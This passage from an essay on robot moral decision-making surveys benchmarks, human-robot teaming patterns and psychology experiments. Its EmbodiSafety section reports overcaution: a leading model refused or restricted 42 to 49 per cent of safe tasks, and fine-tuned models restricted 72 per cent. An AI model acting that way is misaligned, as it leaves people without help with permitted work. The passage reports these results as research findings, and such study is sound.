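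MORPH-1K is also an easier test of buried features than Kilov and colleagues' second experiment. The MORPH-1K researchers used a dictionary that scores more than 3,000 words for moral content, and they favoured high-scoring cases as the clearest examples. The added details diluted the moral words, whereas Kilov and colleagues had removed loaded language. A model that relied heavily on moral vocabulary could do well on MORPH-1K and still miss the pack of gum.

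### Moral content or the word "morally"

Researchers can look inside a model to find out what it responds to. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) did this with 14 models in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differed in a word or two, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Some pairs differed morally. Others differed by another standard, such as prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and a third group described better and worse things without judging anyone's conduct. Five people rated the pairs without knowing their intended categories, and the researchers kept 227 pairs. They showed each pair to the models with and without the word "morally" at the end.

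The researchers first studied attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. They copied a head's output from one phrase of a pair into the model while it processed the other phrase, and measured how much the model's judgement changed. The ten heads in each model that had seemed specific to moral judgement were also used for other kinds of judgement. With "morally" in the prompt, their share of the effect was just as large when the model judged a risky shortcut or a rude remark as when it judged a theft. Without the word, their share was about 10 per cent smaller for moral pairs than for pairs judged by other standards. The heads do matter to moral judgement, however. On 400 longer scenarios, removing them reduced the difference between a model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten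 random heads.

The researchers also examined "features", patterns that a separate program extracts from a model's internal state. The features that had seemed related to morality responded mostly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt, and much less to what the phrase was about.

An alarm connected to those features would detect the word "morally", but the Marine's situation does not come labelled with that word. An alarm connected to the attention heads would also go off for bad manners. But the models do contain the information a better alarm would need. When the researchers gave them a few examples and asked what each phrase was "a matter of", the models favoured the same standard as the human raters 81 to 92 per cent of the time. In seven of the eight models tested further, removing the part of the internal state that carries this information weakened moral judgements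 by 2 to 11 per cent. The models can therefore distinguish moral matters from matters of taste, although they judge both using much the same internal mechanisms. These were fairly small models reading short phrases, so an alarm for a robot would need tests on scenes in which nobody has already put the moral issue into words.

### Tests for robots

In a written case, Sternberg's first step is already done for the model, because the writer noticed the thin children and mentioned them. A robot has to notice them in a camera image while it is doing something else, and soon enough to act. Google DeepMind developed its ASIMOV benchmarks to test abilities like these. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which is based on reports of injuries treated in US hospitals, including one about a three-year-old with a pill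 from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The researchers turned such reports into 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos, and asked models what injury was likely, how severe it would be and when someone could last have prevented it.

Three leading models of the time identified the likely injury in an average of 92 per cent of the written scenarios. They did worse at judging whether a proposed action was safe, where the best score was 74 per cent. Their accuracy was also lower with videos than with text, by 40 points for GPT-5 and 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the last moment for preventing an injury to within half a second in 56 per cent of the videos. A half-second delay makes no difference to advice about a written dilemma, but it could make a robot too late to stop a child from swallowing a pill.

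A robot also needs to know what its body can do. Jindal and colleagues gave models 164 images with constraints, such as a weight limit, and asked them to point to objects the robot could safely handle. Even the best model broke the constraints more than a third of the time. Smaller and faster models, which a robot can run without waiting for a distant computer, generally scored lower throughout. The models easiest to run on a robot may therefore be the most likely to miss a danger.

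A newer test, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), covers how models respond to a risk as well as whether they recognise it. It gave 16 models 1,632 tasks based on generated images and sequences of images. The models had to choose a response, such as proceeding, refusing, asking a question, adding a precaution or calling for human help. An answer counted as correct only if the model also identified the risk and proposed a workable next step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly answered 56 per cent of the single-image tasks and 62 per cent of the sequence tasks.

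Most of its errors were overcautious. It proceeded in only 3 to 5 per cent of the cases that called for a restriction or human help, but failed to proceed in 42 to 49 per cent of the cases where it could safely have done so. Training can make this worse. When Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 examples, the models' overall scores improved, but both then restricted 72 per cent of the safe tasks in the image sequences.

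Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark in July 2026. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it tests whether the model directing a robot refuses unsafe actions, can predict whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

All of these tests mainly concern physical safety, which is only part of morality. A care robot could pass every one and still fail to recognise that it is wrong to tell a patient her son had telephoned when he hadn't. The written tests cover lies and betrayals but don't require a robot to interpret camera images or respond in limited time. A robot that works with people needs to pass both kinds of test, and preferably one that combines them, such as having to notice a lie while carrying tea to a patient.

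### Why most alerts can be false

Even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if morally loaded decisions are rare. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 decisions, of which 1 per cent are morally loaded, and its detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Routine | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

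The detector catches 95 of the 100 morally loaded decisions, but only 95 of its 590 alerts, or about 16 per cent, are correct. False alarms outnumber correct alerts because routine decisions are 99 times as common as morally loaded ones.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare such detectors, because one that never raised an alert would classify about 99 per cent of decisions correctly but miss every morally loaded one. An alert from the first detector is still informative, since it raises the probability that a decision is morally loaded from 1 to 16 per cent. Whether that justifies an interruption depends on how serious a mistake would be and on what happens after an alert.

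The result also depends on where the robot works. If 10 per cent of a nursing robot's decisions were morally loaded, 68 per cent of the same detector's alerts would be correct. A rover on Mars would face so few such decisions that almost all of its alerts would be false. If 1 per cent of decisions were morally loaded, as in the original example, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent, without missing any more cases, for half of the alerts to be correct.

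Real models may do much worse. If Claude Opus 5.5 performed on these 10,000 decisions as it did on Cui and colleagues' single images, it would catch about 95 of the morally loaded ones and interrupt about 4,870 routine ones, so only 2 per cent of its alerts would be correct. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Cui and colleagues built their scenes around hazards, and most of a delivery robot's decisions are as clearly routine as the pothole example. Still, a detector that misses few morally loaded decisions can be unusable if it interrupts too many routine ones.

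Engineers can reduce false alarms by checking each alert with a second detector. A fast classifier might examine all 10,000 decisions and pass its 590 alerts to a slower language model. If the second detector is also right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of the first one's, about 90 real alerts and 25 false ones remain, so 78 per cent are correct. However, the two together miss about ten morally loaded decisions instead of five. The gain is smaller if both detectors rely on the same camera, because both may well misclassify the same sandbag as a wounded man.

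## Dividing decisions between robots and people

A robot that detects a moral decision can make it by itself or pass it to a person. Some philosophers think nobody should sell robots that make such decisions themselves. Others would allow robots to make only some of them, and then someone has to work out which ones, who watches for the others, and how a person takes over.

### Whether to build artificial moral agents

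*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) makes the best-known case against such machines. It defines an artificial moral agent as a robot that can reason morally about a situation without a person's input at the time, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. The definition does not require the robot to be responsible for anything.

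They argue that being in a morally charged situation is different from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt the frail people it works with. Its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls, estimates the risk of a heart attack from the caller's breathing and speech. Lives depend on these calls, but the program only informs the human operator, who makes the decisions. The growing use of robots in hospitals and armies therefore doesn't mean that robots must make moral decisions there.

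Scheutz argued that only morally competent robots can minimise harm to people, because any ordinary situation can become a moral one. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that the same reasoning would require moral competence in factory robots, and even in an internet-connected kettle that might leak its owner's data. People have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features, such as the guard on a lawnmower, or by limiting their use to certain places. The same approach works for unpredictable programs. Nobody can foresee AlphaGo's next move, but this does no harm because the program only plays Go.

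They also doubt that engineers would know which moral judgements to build in. For example, a car that won't start if its driver has been drinking could stop a woman who has had a few drinks from escaping a violent partner. Even if machines could make such decisions well, people who relied on them might lose their own moral skills. They therefore recommend a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

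Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that a toaster only needs to be safe but that some machines need more. They describe three kinds of case:

- *Harm through inaction.* A safe robot won't push a man into a river, but it won't pull him out either.
- *One person's safety against another's.* A triage robot may have too little medicine for all its patients.
- *Safety against another value.* A patient may refuse a pill that would do her good.

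In such cases they would want a machine that reasons morally, provided that passing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. This condition excludes many of their own examples, because a care robot whose patient refuses a pill can usually call a nurse, and a hospital triage robot can usually call a doctor.

A self-driving car about to crash can't refer the decision to a person. Restricting where it drives would help only partly. Robbins later proposed to "envelop" AI systems, much as a dishwasher washes dishes inside a closed box. A car's envelope would be a zone without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave everyone outside the zones exposed to human drivers, who are more dangerous, and that a person or an animal could still get in.

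The case of a self-driving car that can't avoid hitting someone doesn't show that machines have to do much moral reasoning. Formosa and Ryan would call the car a simple artificial moral agent if it counted the pedestrians in each lane and swerved towards the smaller group because that maximises happiness. Their opponents could say that the engineers made this judgement long before the crash and that the car only counts pedestrians. Both descriptions fit the same car, so this part of the dispute is largely about what to call a machine that applies a moral rule. A moratorium on artificial moral agents wouldn't remove the decision, since a car without the rule would still hit somebody.

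The drunk driver's case also supports a moratorium less than it seems to. A lock that never makes exceptions already has a moral judgement built into it, and that judgement is a bad one when the driver is in danger. Formosa and Ryan would prefer a car that could take the danger into account. A button that connected the driver to someone who could release the lock might work as well, and it would leave the judgement to a person. Formosa and Ryan agree that people could lose moral skills and so should be careful about which decisions they hand over and how often, especially in care work. They regard this as a reason to limit such machines rather than abandon them.

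### Deciding by the point of the activity

One way to set limits is to ask what an activity is for. In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) call an activity *goal-directed* if its main purpose lies outside it. Most people drive in order to arrive, so any safe and quick way of getting there will do. An activity is *practice-oriented* if its purpose lies largely in doing it, like spending an evening with friends. Sending a robot to the pub to exchange news with them would defeat that purpose. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe think people may give goal-directed work to robots but should arguably keep practice-oriented work for themselves.

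Many activities have both kinds of purpose. If lifting a patient is seen as moving him from bed to a wheelchair, a machine may do it more safely than a nurse. But a nurse who lifts him also makes eye contact, sees how he is and earns the trust he needs to be honest about his symptoms later. Since both views of lifting are legitimate, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would generally let patients choose. Some old people would rather use a machine to get up than depend on another person.

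That choice has limits. A nursing home can't satisfy every preference, and a robot shouldn't lower a patient over the side of a balcony because he asks it to. The choice also requires human help to remain available, but once an institution has bought lifting robots, it will face economic pressure to use them for everyone.

Sometimes people can physically separate the two sides of an activity. Nurses collect urine from children on chemotherapy so that a laboratory can test it for toxins from the treatment. The toxins can pass through the skin, and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing. Taking the sample may embarrass the child and does little for their relationship with the nurse. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe therefore discuss an imaginary robot, the "wee-bot", that would do only this part of the job. It drives to the child's room and waits until a nurse confirms that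 she is there. It takes the sample from the toilet or a waste bin and returns to the nurse, who either sends it to the laboratory or has the robot analyze it. The nurse remains responsible for getting the result to the oncologist.

This approach is useful because it divides jobs into parts instead of giving a whole job to a robot or a person, but it doesn't identify the moral decisions within a part. Surgery is one of its standard examples of goal-directed activity, yet a surgical robot can still face a moral dilemma partway through an operation. Delivering medicine is also goal-directed. An army could reasonably give the whole delivery to a robot and still need a plan for the injured Marine.

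### Four ways to share a moral decision

Engineers already have methods for dividing work between people and robots while it is under way. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that work out at each moment whether the person or the robot should lead, so that the work is fluent and efficient. Van der Waa and colleagues treat moral decisions as work that a team can similarly divide. The team has to watch for these decisions, which is called moral supervision, as well as make them. If one member watches and another decides, the team also needs a handover of the information the decision requires, including the task's progress and the dangers.

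Researchers describe four patterns for dividing decisions between robots and people, and apply them to surgical robots and surveillance drones. The drones search an area for suspicious people, profile them and warn them.

In the simplest pattern, a person makes all the moral decisions. The drones search by themselves while operators follow their video and intended actions, and an operator steps in before a drone profiles or warns anyone. The drones need no moral abilities, but they must be able to stop and resume at any time. An operator with too many drones can't keep track of them all, and one with too little to do may get distracted or drowsy. In both cases, the operator can miss decisions, and the drones then make them by default, because a drone will go on to profile someone if nobody stops it.

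A second option is for the machine to support the person with explanations. She no longer has to follow the work, only to watch for moral decisions, and when she interrupts, the machine explains what matters morally. Suppose a complication occurs during an operation and the surgeon takes over from the robot to correct it. Correcting it might leave the patient with a lower quality of life than he has said he would accept. The robot has a record of what he said, so it reminds the surgeon and explains how each option would affect him. It needs some model of moral values to select the facts worth mentioning.

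The robot's choice of what to tell the surgeon can bias her. If it mentions what the patient said last month but not the doubts he expressed yesterday, she may make a decision that she would have rejected with all the facts. She also has to notice the moral decision, which is difficult for someone who isn't following the operation closely. Van der Waa and colleagues concede that watching only for moral decisions may be as tiring as watching everything.

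The person and the machine can also decide jointly. The machine monitors the work, while the person is on standby and can do other things. When a drone finds someone it might profile, it calls the operator, describes the situation and helps her decide. It might rule out some options, or suggest one that turned out well in similar cases. This takes much less of the operator's attention, but she can't intervene in work she isn't watching, so a decision that the drone doesn't recognise as moral never reaches her. The handover may also take too long. Since the drone determines when to call her, what she knows and which options she considers, she may contribute little more than her approval.

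Finally, people can specify their values in advance and let the machine both watch and decide. For example, operators might choose between pairs of imaginary cases, such as filming a stranger or risking a theft, and engineers could build a decision model from their answers. The drones would then work alone until the operators repeated the exercise. An investigator could trace a drone's bad decision to the operators' values only if the questions had captured those values and the model had reproduced them. People's values also change, and it is hard to know when to ask again. In 2020 van der Waa and colleagues considered this pattern impossible with the technology of the time. Language models now let machines take account of a much broader range of moral considerations, though the errors that Cui and colleagues found in late 2026 are a reason to keep supervising them.

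| Pattern | Who watches | Who decides | What the machine must do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decides | Person, who also follows the work | Person | Stop and resume at any time | The person has too much or too little to watch |
| Supported human | Person | Person | Also explain what matters morally | The person misses the decision, or the explanation biases her |
| Joint decision | Machine | Both, with the final choice left to the person | Recognise moral decisions, hand over and advise | The machine misses the decision, biases the person or calls too late |
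| Autonomous machine | Machine | Machine | Recognise and make moral decisions using people's values | People's values are wrongly recorded or out of date |

A team can combine these patterns. The drone operators might rely on the machines to alert them about profiling, which usually threatens only a stranger's privacy, but constantly watch any drone that could use force to warn people. They could also change patterns during a task. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, think a robot that has to choose between surveying a building and helping to evacuate a civilian should ideally pass the decision to a human teammate. They recommend that teams agree before a mission on when to switch control between robots and people. For instance, a robot might search a building by itself but work under supervision or remote control when the situation becomes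 morally difficult. If the robot is to trigger the switch, the team has to give it a threshold.

### A rule for handing over

A team could adapt the earlier threshold for fresh moral judgement to handovers. As an illustration, let *p* now be the probability that a decision is morally loaded, *H* the harm that a person would avoid by making it instead of the machine, if it is, and *C* the cost of the delay and of the person's attention. The machine should hand over if

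*p* × *H* > *C*

*H* measures only the person's advantage over the machine. If both would decide equally well, *H* is zero and there is no reason to interrupt anyone, even if the decision is grave.

To compare harm with attention, the team can measure both in minutes of an operator's work. Suppose a drone uses the detector from the earlier false-alarm example, so 16 per cent of its alerts are correct. It raises an alert before profiling a man. Asking the operator takes two minutes, and the delay is as bad as losing another minute, so *C* is 3. If the team would give up 60 minutes to prevent a wrongful profile, *p* × *H* is 0.16 × 60, or 9.6. This is more than *C*, so the drone should hand the decision to the operator, although the alert is probably false. If the team would give up only 15 minutes, *p* × *H* is 2.4, which is less than *C*, and the drone should follow its routine.

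The rule also covers decisions that raise no alert. Of the 9,410 decisions that the same detector passes as routine, 5 are morally loaded, so *p* is about 0.05 per cent. With *H* at 60, *p* × *H* is only 0.03, far too little to justify an interruption. But if a life is at stake and the team values it at 100,000 minutes, roughly a year of one operator's work, *p* × *H* is about 53, and the drone should hand over every decision, even without an alert.

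No operator could keep up with 10,000 decisions, which would take 333 hours at two minutes each. A better response is to use a more sensitive detector where lives are at stake and accept more false alarms there, or to have someone watch continuously where such decisions are likely.

Even the ordinary alerts take up much of the operators' time. In 10,000 decisions the detector raises 590 alerts, which take 1,180 minutes, or about 20 hours, to handle. False alarms account for 16.5 of those hours. If a fleet makes 10,000 decisions a day and operators work in shifts with one on duty at a time, the operator on duty would be busy 82 per cent of the time.

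That might seem manageable, but alerts don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, and one operator handles them in order, the average wait is

*ρs* / 2(1 − *ρ*)

where *s* is the time each alert takes and *ρ* is the share of time the operator is busy. With *s* at 2 minutes and *ρ* at 0.82, the average wait is about four and a half minutes before the operator even looks at an alert. An injured man may not have that long. It also means that *C* isn't fixed, because each handover delays the ones behind it. A robot that considers only its own decision will therefore hand over too often when the operator is busy.

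With a second detector to check the alerts, the remaining 115 or so would take less than four hours, and the average wait would fall to about 11 seconds. The fleet would also miss about five more decisions, which is a good trade if those lead to minor invasions of privacy but a terrible one if they lead to casualties.

If a team agrees with Semler that people may have grounds to keep certain decisions for themselves, it can list those decisions in advance. The robot can then hand them to a person whenever there is time, regardless of the value of *p* × *H*.

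### When handing over does not help

Often there is no time to hand a decision over to a person. A surgeon has time to consider how to disinfect a wound, but not how to stop a bleed. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 280 metres in ten seconds, which is hardly enough time for a passenger to put down a book and understand what is happening on the road. Formosa and Ryan point out that a human driver with a split second to choose acts on instinct, whereas a car might still have time to take moral considerations into account. But the car can use only considerations it acquired earlier, through programming or training, so when there is no time for a handover, people have to make their share of the decisions in advance.

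Sometimes a machine can delay a decision without ruling out any of its options. The medicine robot could stop beside the Marine and call a medic, which would delay the delivery by only a minute or two. But a surgical robot that stops in the middle of a delicate cut, or a car that stops in the fast lane, may do more harm than it would by choosing either option. Designers need to find a safe way for the machine to wait during each task, and to decide what it will do if nobody answers its call.

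A person may also have time but lack the context. Someone on standby may have been writing a report when the call came, so she needs to know what the machine has detected, how certain the detection is, what the options are, how long she has and what will happen if she does nothing. If the machine mistakes a sandbag for a casualty and she sees only its summary, she can't correct the mistake. The camera image would help her more than a longer explanation, and she will judge the situation more independently if she sees the image before the machine's recommendation.

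Training also helps, and Webb and Hunt suggest teaching team members how a robot makes its decisions and where it may fail. But emergency teams often form on the spot, and firefighters may have to work with an unfamiliar type of robot. If a person has less information than the robot and can't catch up in time, *H* may be negative, in which case a handover will make the decision worse.

In other cases, the person is there mainly to take the blame. In the first two patterns in the table, the human is responsible for every moral decision, including the ones she misses, which Van der Waa and colleagues count as an advantage. They also warn that she may become an "ethical scapegoat" if the team applies the human-decides pattern wrongly. Suppose an operator has to watch twenty drones, and one follows the wrong man for an hour. If nobody could have followed twenty screens at once, she had no real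 control over that drone, and her presence only seems to close the responsibility gap. The blame then belongs to whoever assigned her twenty drones.

It is fair to hold a drone operator responsible only if she had the time, the information and the authority to decide differently. Her employer's records would provide some evidence of this. If operators approve every recommendation within seconds, and get into trouble only for delays, the machine is in effect making the decisions. Webb and Hunt want teams to define people's moral and legal responsibility for their robots' actions before a mission begins, but doing so wouldn't give an operator more control over the drones.

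### How OpenAI divides judgement

The developer of a general-purpose language model can't list the moral decisions the model will face, because it doesn't know what people will use the model for. OpenAI addresses this problem in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the revision was needed because, as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, but they also have to remain faithful to human intent and oversight. The Spec now rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

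People set the limits and keep the power to intervene. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when they conflict. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section of the Model Spec on oversight requires a model to remain correctable, to make errors and risks visible, and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

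Within these limits, the Spec leaves much to the model, which has to use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. It also has to consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions and the circumstances of the people affected, and follow the relevant social and professional norms. Much of this is moral supervision, so in van der Waa and colleagues' terms the machine does most of the supervising and also makes many of the smaller decisions.

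This division differs from a list of decisions that a machine must hand over. If a model of this kind directed the medicine robot, it would have to judge what the officer who gave the order would want, because the order wouldn't mention casualties. The officer could still overrule the model or shut it down, but only if she knew about the Marine, so the arrangement depends on the requirement to make risks visible.

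The five values can also conflict. If the officer ordered the robot to stop for nothing, faithfulness to her intent favours driving on, but harm minimisation may favour stopping. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one, which he considers solid, but criticises many of the new examples. In these examples, several considerations all favour the same answer, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in a difficult case.

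The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but KIberblick quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A hospital or an army that wanted to know which decisions a model would pass to a person would have to test the model on cases from its own work.

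## Experiments on handing moral decisions to machines

An army or hospital that plans to share moral decisions with machines needs to know whether people will accept this and how they will behave once it happens. Psychologists have studied acceptance by asking people who they think should make a decision, and behaviour by having people work with a machine or give it orders.

### The aversion to machine decisions

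*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported nine studies with online participants from the United States and Canada, usually about 240 in each. In most of them, each participant read about either a human or a machine making a decision and rated how acceptable that was, from 1 to 5. In one story, a car has hit a boy, who will probably be paralysed for life. An operation could cure him but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Depending on the version, a doctor or a computer decides to operate.

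| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Surgery, and the boy dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Surgery, and the boy recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Participants found the machine less acceptable even when they knew the decision had turned out well, so the aversion can't come only from an expectation that machines will choose badly. But they didn't always find human decision-makers acceptable either, rating both the doctor whose patient died and the colonel who ordered the failed strike below 3, the middle of the scale.

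Bigman and Gray argue that people are averse to machines making moral decisions because they think such decisions require a mind that can both think and feel. In the parole study, participants rated a human committee at 3.88 for thought and 3.70 for feeling, and a computer at 2.73 and 1.20. Such ratings account statistically for much of the aversion. In the missile study, participants rated the colonel 1.28 points more acceptable than the computer. About 0.86 of those points were attributable to the computer's perceived lack of feeling, 0.20 to its perceived lack of thought, and 0.22 to neither. But in the study where the boy recovered, only the perceived lack of thought made a significant difference.

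This kind of analysis can't establish causation, because someone who dislikes a computer choosing may rate its mind lower for that reason. Bigman and Gray also ran a direct test by giving the computer an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions. Its rating for feeling rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but its acceptability hardly changed. They suggest that a machine that seems to feel also unsettles people, which could have cancelled out any benefit.

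Two other changes, limiting the computer to advising the doctor and raising its success rate, worked better. When 100 people chose who should decide about the surgery, 64 chose the doctor with the computer's advice, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer alone. In another study, 7 per cent of participants preferred the computer when it and the doctor both had a success rate of 75 per cent, and 72 per cent preferred it when its rate was 95 per cent. But when each participant rated only one of them instead of seeing the two side by side, a higher success rate made no significant difference.

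Bigman and Gray did not compare moral decisions with decisions that had no moral weight, so their participants may have objected to machines making any difficult decision about people, moral or not.

### Whether the aversion has lasted

None of those participants had used a modern language model. More recent work suggests that people still object to machines making moral decisions but accept them in some other roles. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025), participants who read about a driving dilemma reported more anger, fear and shame, and less sympathy, towards an AI driver than towards a human one.

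People respond better to machines that give moral advice than to machines that make moral decisions. In a pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), business students, academics and clergy found language models' ethical advice as valuable as a human expert's. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people often rated models' moral advice highly but remained reluctant to give machines moral authority.

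People may also accept machines that enforce rules. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, distinguish making a moral decision from upholding one already made. For example, a clothing company that has banned forced labour might use a program to check its suppliers' records. Across five studies, consumers judged AI more favourably than humans in this role because they thought it had no ulterior motives. People therefore seem to object more to machines making moral judgements than to machines handling moral matters. In practice, enforcing a rule is hard to separate from making judgements, since someone has to decide whether an ambiguous contract counts as forced labour.

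Three experiments in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) found that people's reactions to an AI's verdict depended about as much on whether the verdict fitted their moral and political values as on their general attitude to AI.

People's private behaviour may also differ from their survey answers. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), participants could let a language model make decisions that affected another person's payoff. When the other person couldn't tell, participants delegated 41 per cent of their decisions on average. But small payoffs are very different from parole or surgery, so this doesn't show that the aversion to machines making grave decisions is insincere.

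### Triage with an artificial partner

To find out how professionals experience sharing moral decisions, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, had seven healthcare professionals perform simulated triage during a pandemic. In each round, they had to send 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. After a round alone, the professionals worked with a program in three arrangements, which resemble some of the four team patterns that van der Waa had helped to describe a year earlier:

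- *Advice:* the program recommended a treatment and estimated the patient's chances, and the professional decided.
- *Allocation:* the program dealt with straightforward patients and passed morally difficult ones to the professional, who could change this division.
- *Autonomy:* the program decided about everyone, using values the professional had stated in a questionnaire, and the professional could only watch.

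In the last two arrangements, the program gave patients 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. The professional answered a questionnaire about whether age, profession, gender and family situation should count, and the program added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each factor that did. Patients needed at least 2.5 points for intensive care and 1.5 for the ward. If all four factors counted, a patient with average symptoms could reach 3 points and go to intensive care, while a severely ill one could fall to 2 and go to the ward.

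The professionals felt most in control when the program only advised them, and five of the seven ranked this arrangement first. They also felt highly responsible for the patients, with an average rating of 4.58 out of 5. The rating fell slightly, to 4.16, when the program took some of the patients. Most then found it hard to keep track of all the patients, partly because the program could fill beds they needed for their own. When the program decided alone, they did not feel responsible for its decisions. Nobody felt that the questionnaire had given them control, even though it had shaped what the program did. Six ranked this arrangement last, and the seventh would accept it only with the power to overrule the program.

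The program offered explanations, but the professionals seldom read them because they felt rushed. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Afterwards they all called the explanations useful. Many changed their minds when the program's advice differed from their own view. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice came from the pooled choices of ten non-experts.

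Seven people are too few to show how professionals in general would react. They also all tried the arrangements in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected their opinions. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (2025), Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues repeated the task with 21 people who had no medical background, varied the order and measured the results. More patients survived when a person received advice from the program or divided the patients with it than when either decided alone. Participants followed the ethical guidelines most often when they divided the patients.

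Yet participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between arrangements, even when the program made every decision. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the result is a reason not to treat a feeling of control as evidence of control. The treatment decisions also had no measurable relation to the values participants had stated beforehand, even when the program was using those values. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that their questionnaire measured people's values poorly. That is a serious problem for any plan to let a machine decide alone using values people gave it in advance.

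In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) had 72 people supervise a simulated firefighting robot. A program estimated how morally sensitive each decision was and left the less sensitive ones to the robot. Participants trusted the robot more on moral matters, and had more meaningful control over it, when it kept fewer decisions. They took more decisions back from the robot, especially sensitive ones, when it explained a decision's possible consequences. Most participants were young and highly educated, and none was in danger.

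### How advice changes the final decision

Most people in Bigman and Gray's study wanted a doctor to decide with a computer's advice. This keeps a person in charge, but the advice may largely determine the decision. In *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), a thesis that used the same triage simulation, participants received advice from a program that gave no explanations. When the program was biased, they failed to correct for it.

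Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied advisers that people knew well. Sixty-two US military cadets spent three months working with an adviser in a course on strategy. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose, in an imaginary war, among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would lead to about six million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the civilians to about four million.

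After making a first choice, each cadet received written advice to minimise total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The robot and the human were almost equally persuasive, at 49 and 48 per cent. The cadets then received the opposite advice, to protect civilians even if more people died overall. Of the 30 who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and about half of the 30 returned to their first choice.

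The experiment had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because the researchers kept asking. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is not a fault. But if an adviser can move many people one way and then back within a single session, the order in which it presents the considerations may matter as much as the person's own judgement. Presenting both considerations together would give the person a fairer choice.

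### Delegation and dishonesty

People also influence machines, through the instructions they give. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how the form of the instructions affects honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. The true total was 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a simple program do it:

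| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| They chose example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study had 801 participants and let those who could delegate choose whether to do so. Its results were very similar. Köbis and colleagues think vaguer instructions make cheating easier because people can profit from a lie without spelling it out.

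The last figure exaggerates the dishonesty somewhat. The dial had seven settings, and only full accuracy counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have had a 14 per cent chance of counting as honest. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the totals that people reported or requested, and the order of the four conditions is hard to explain by chance.

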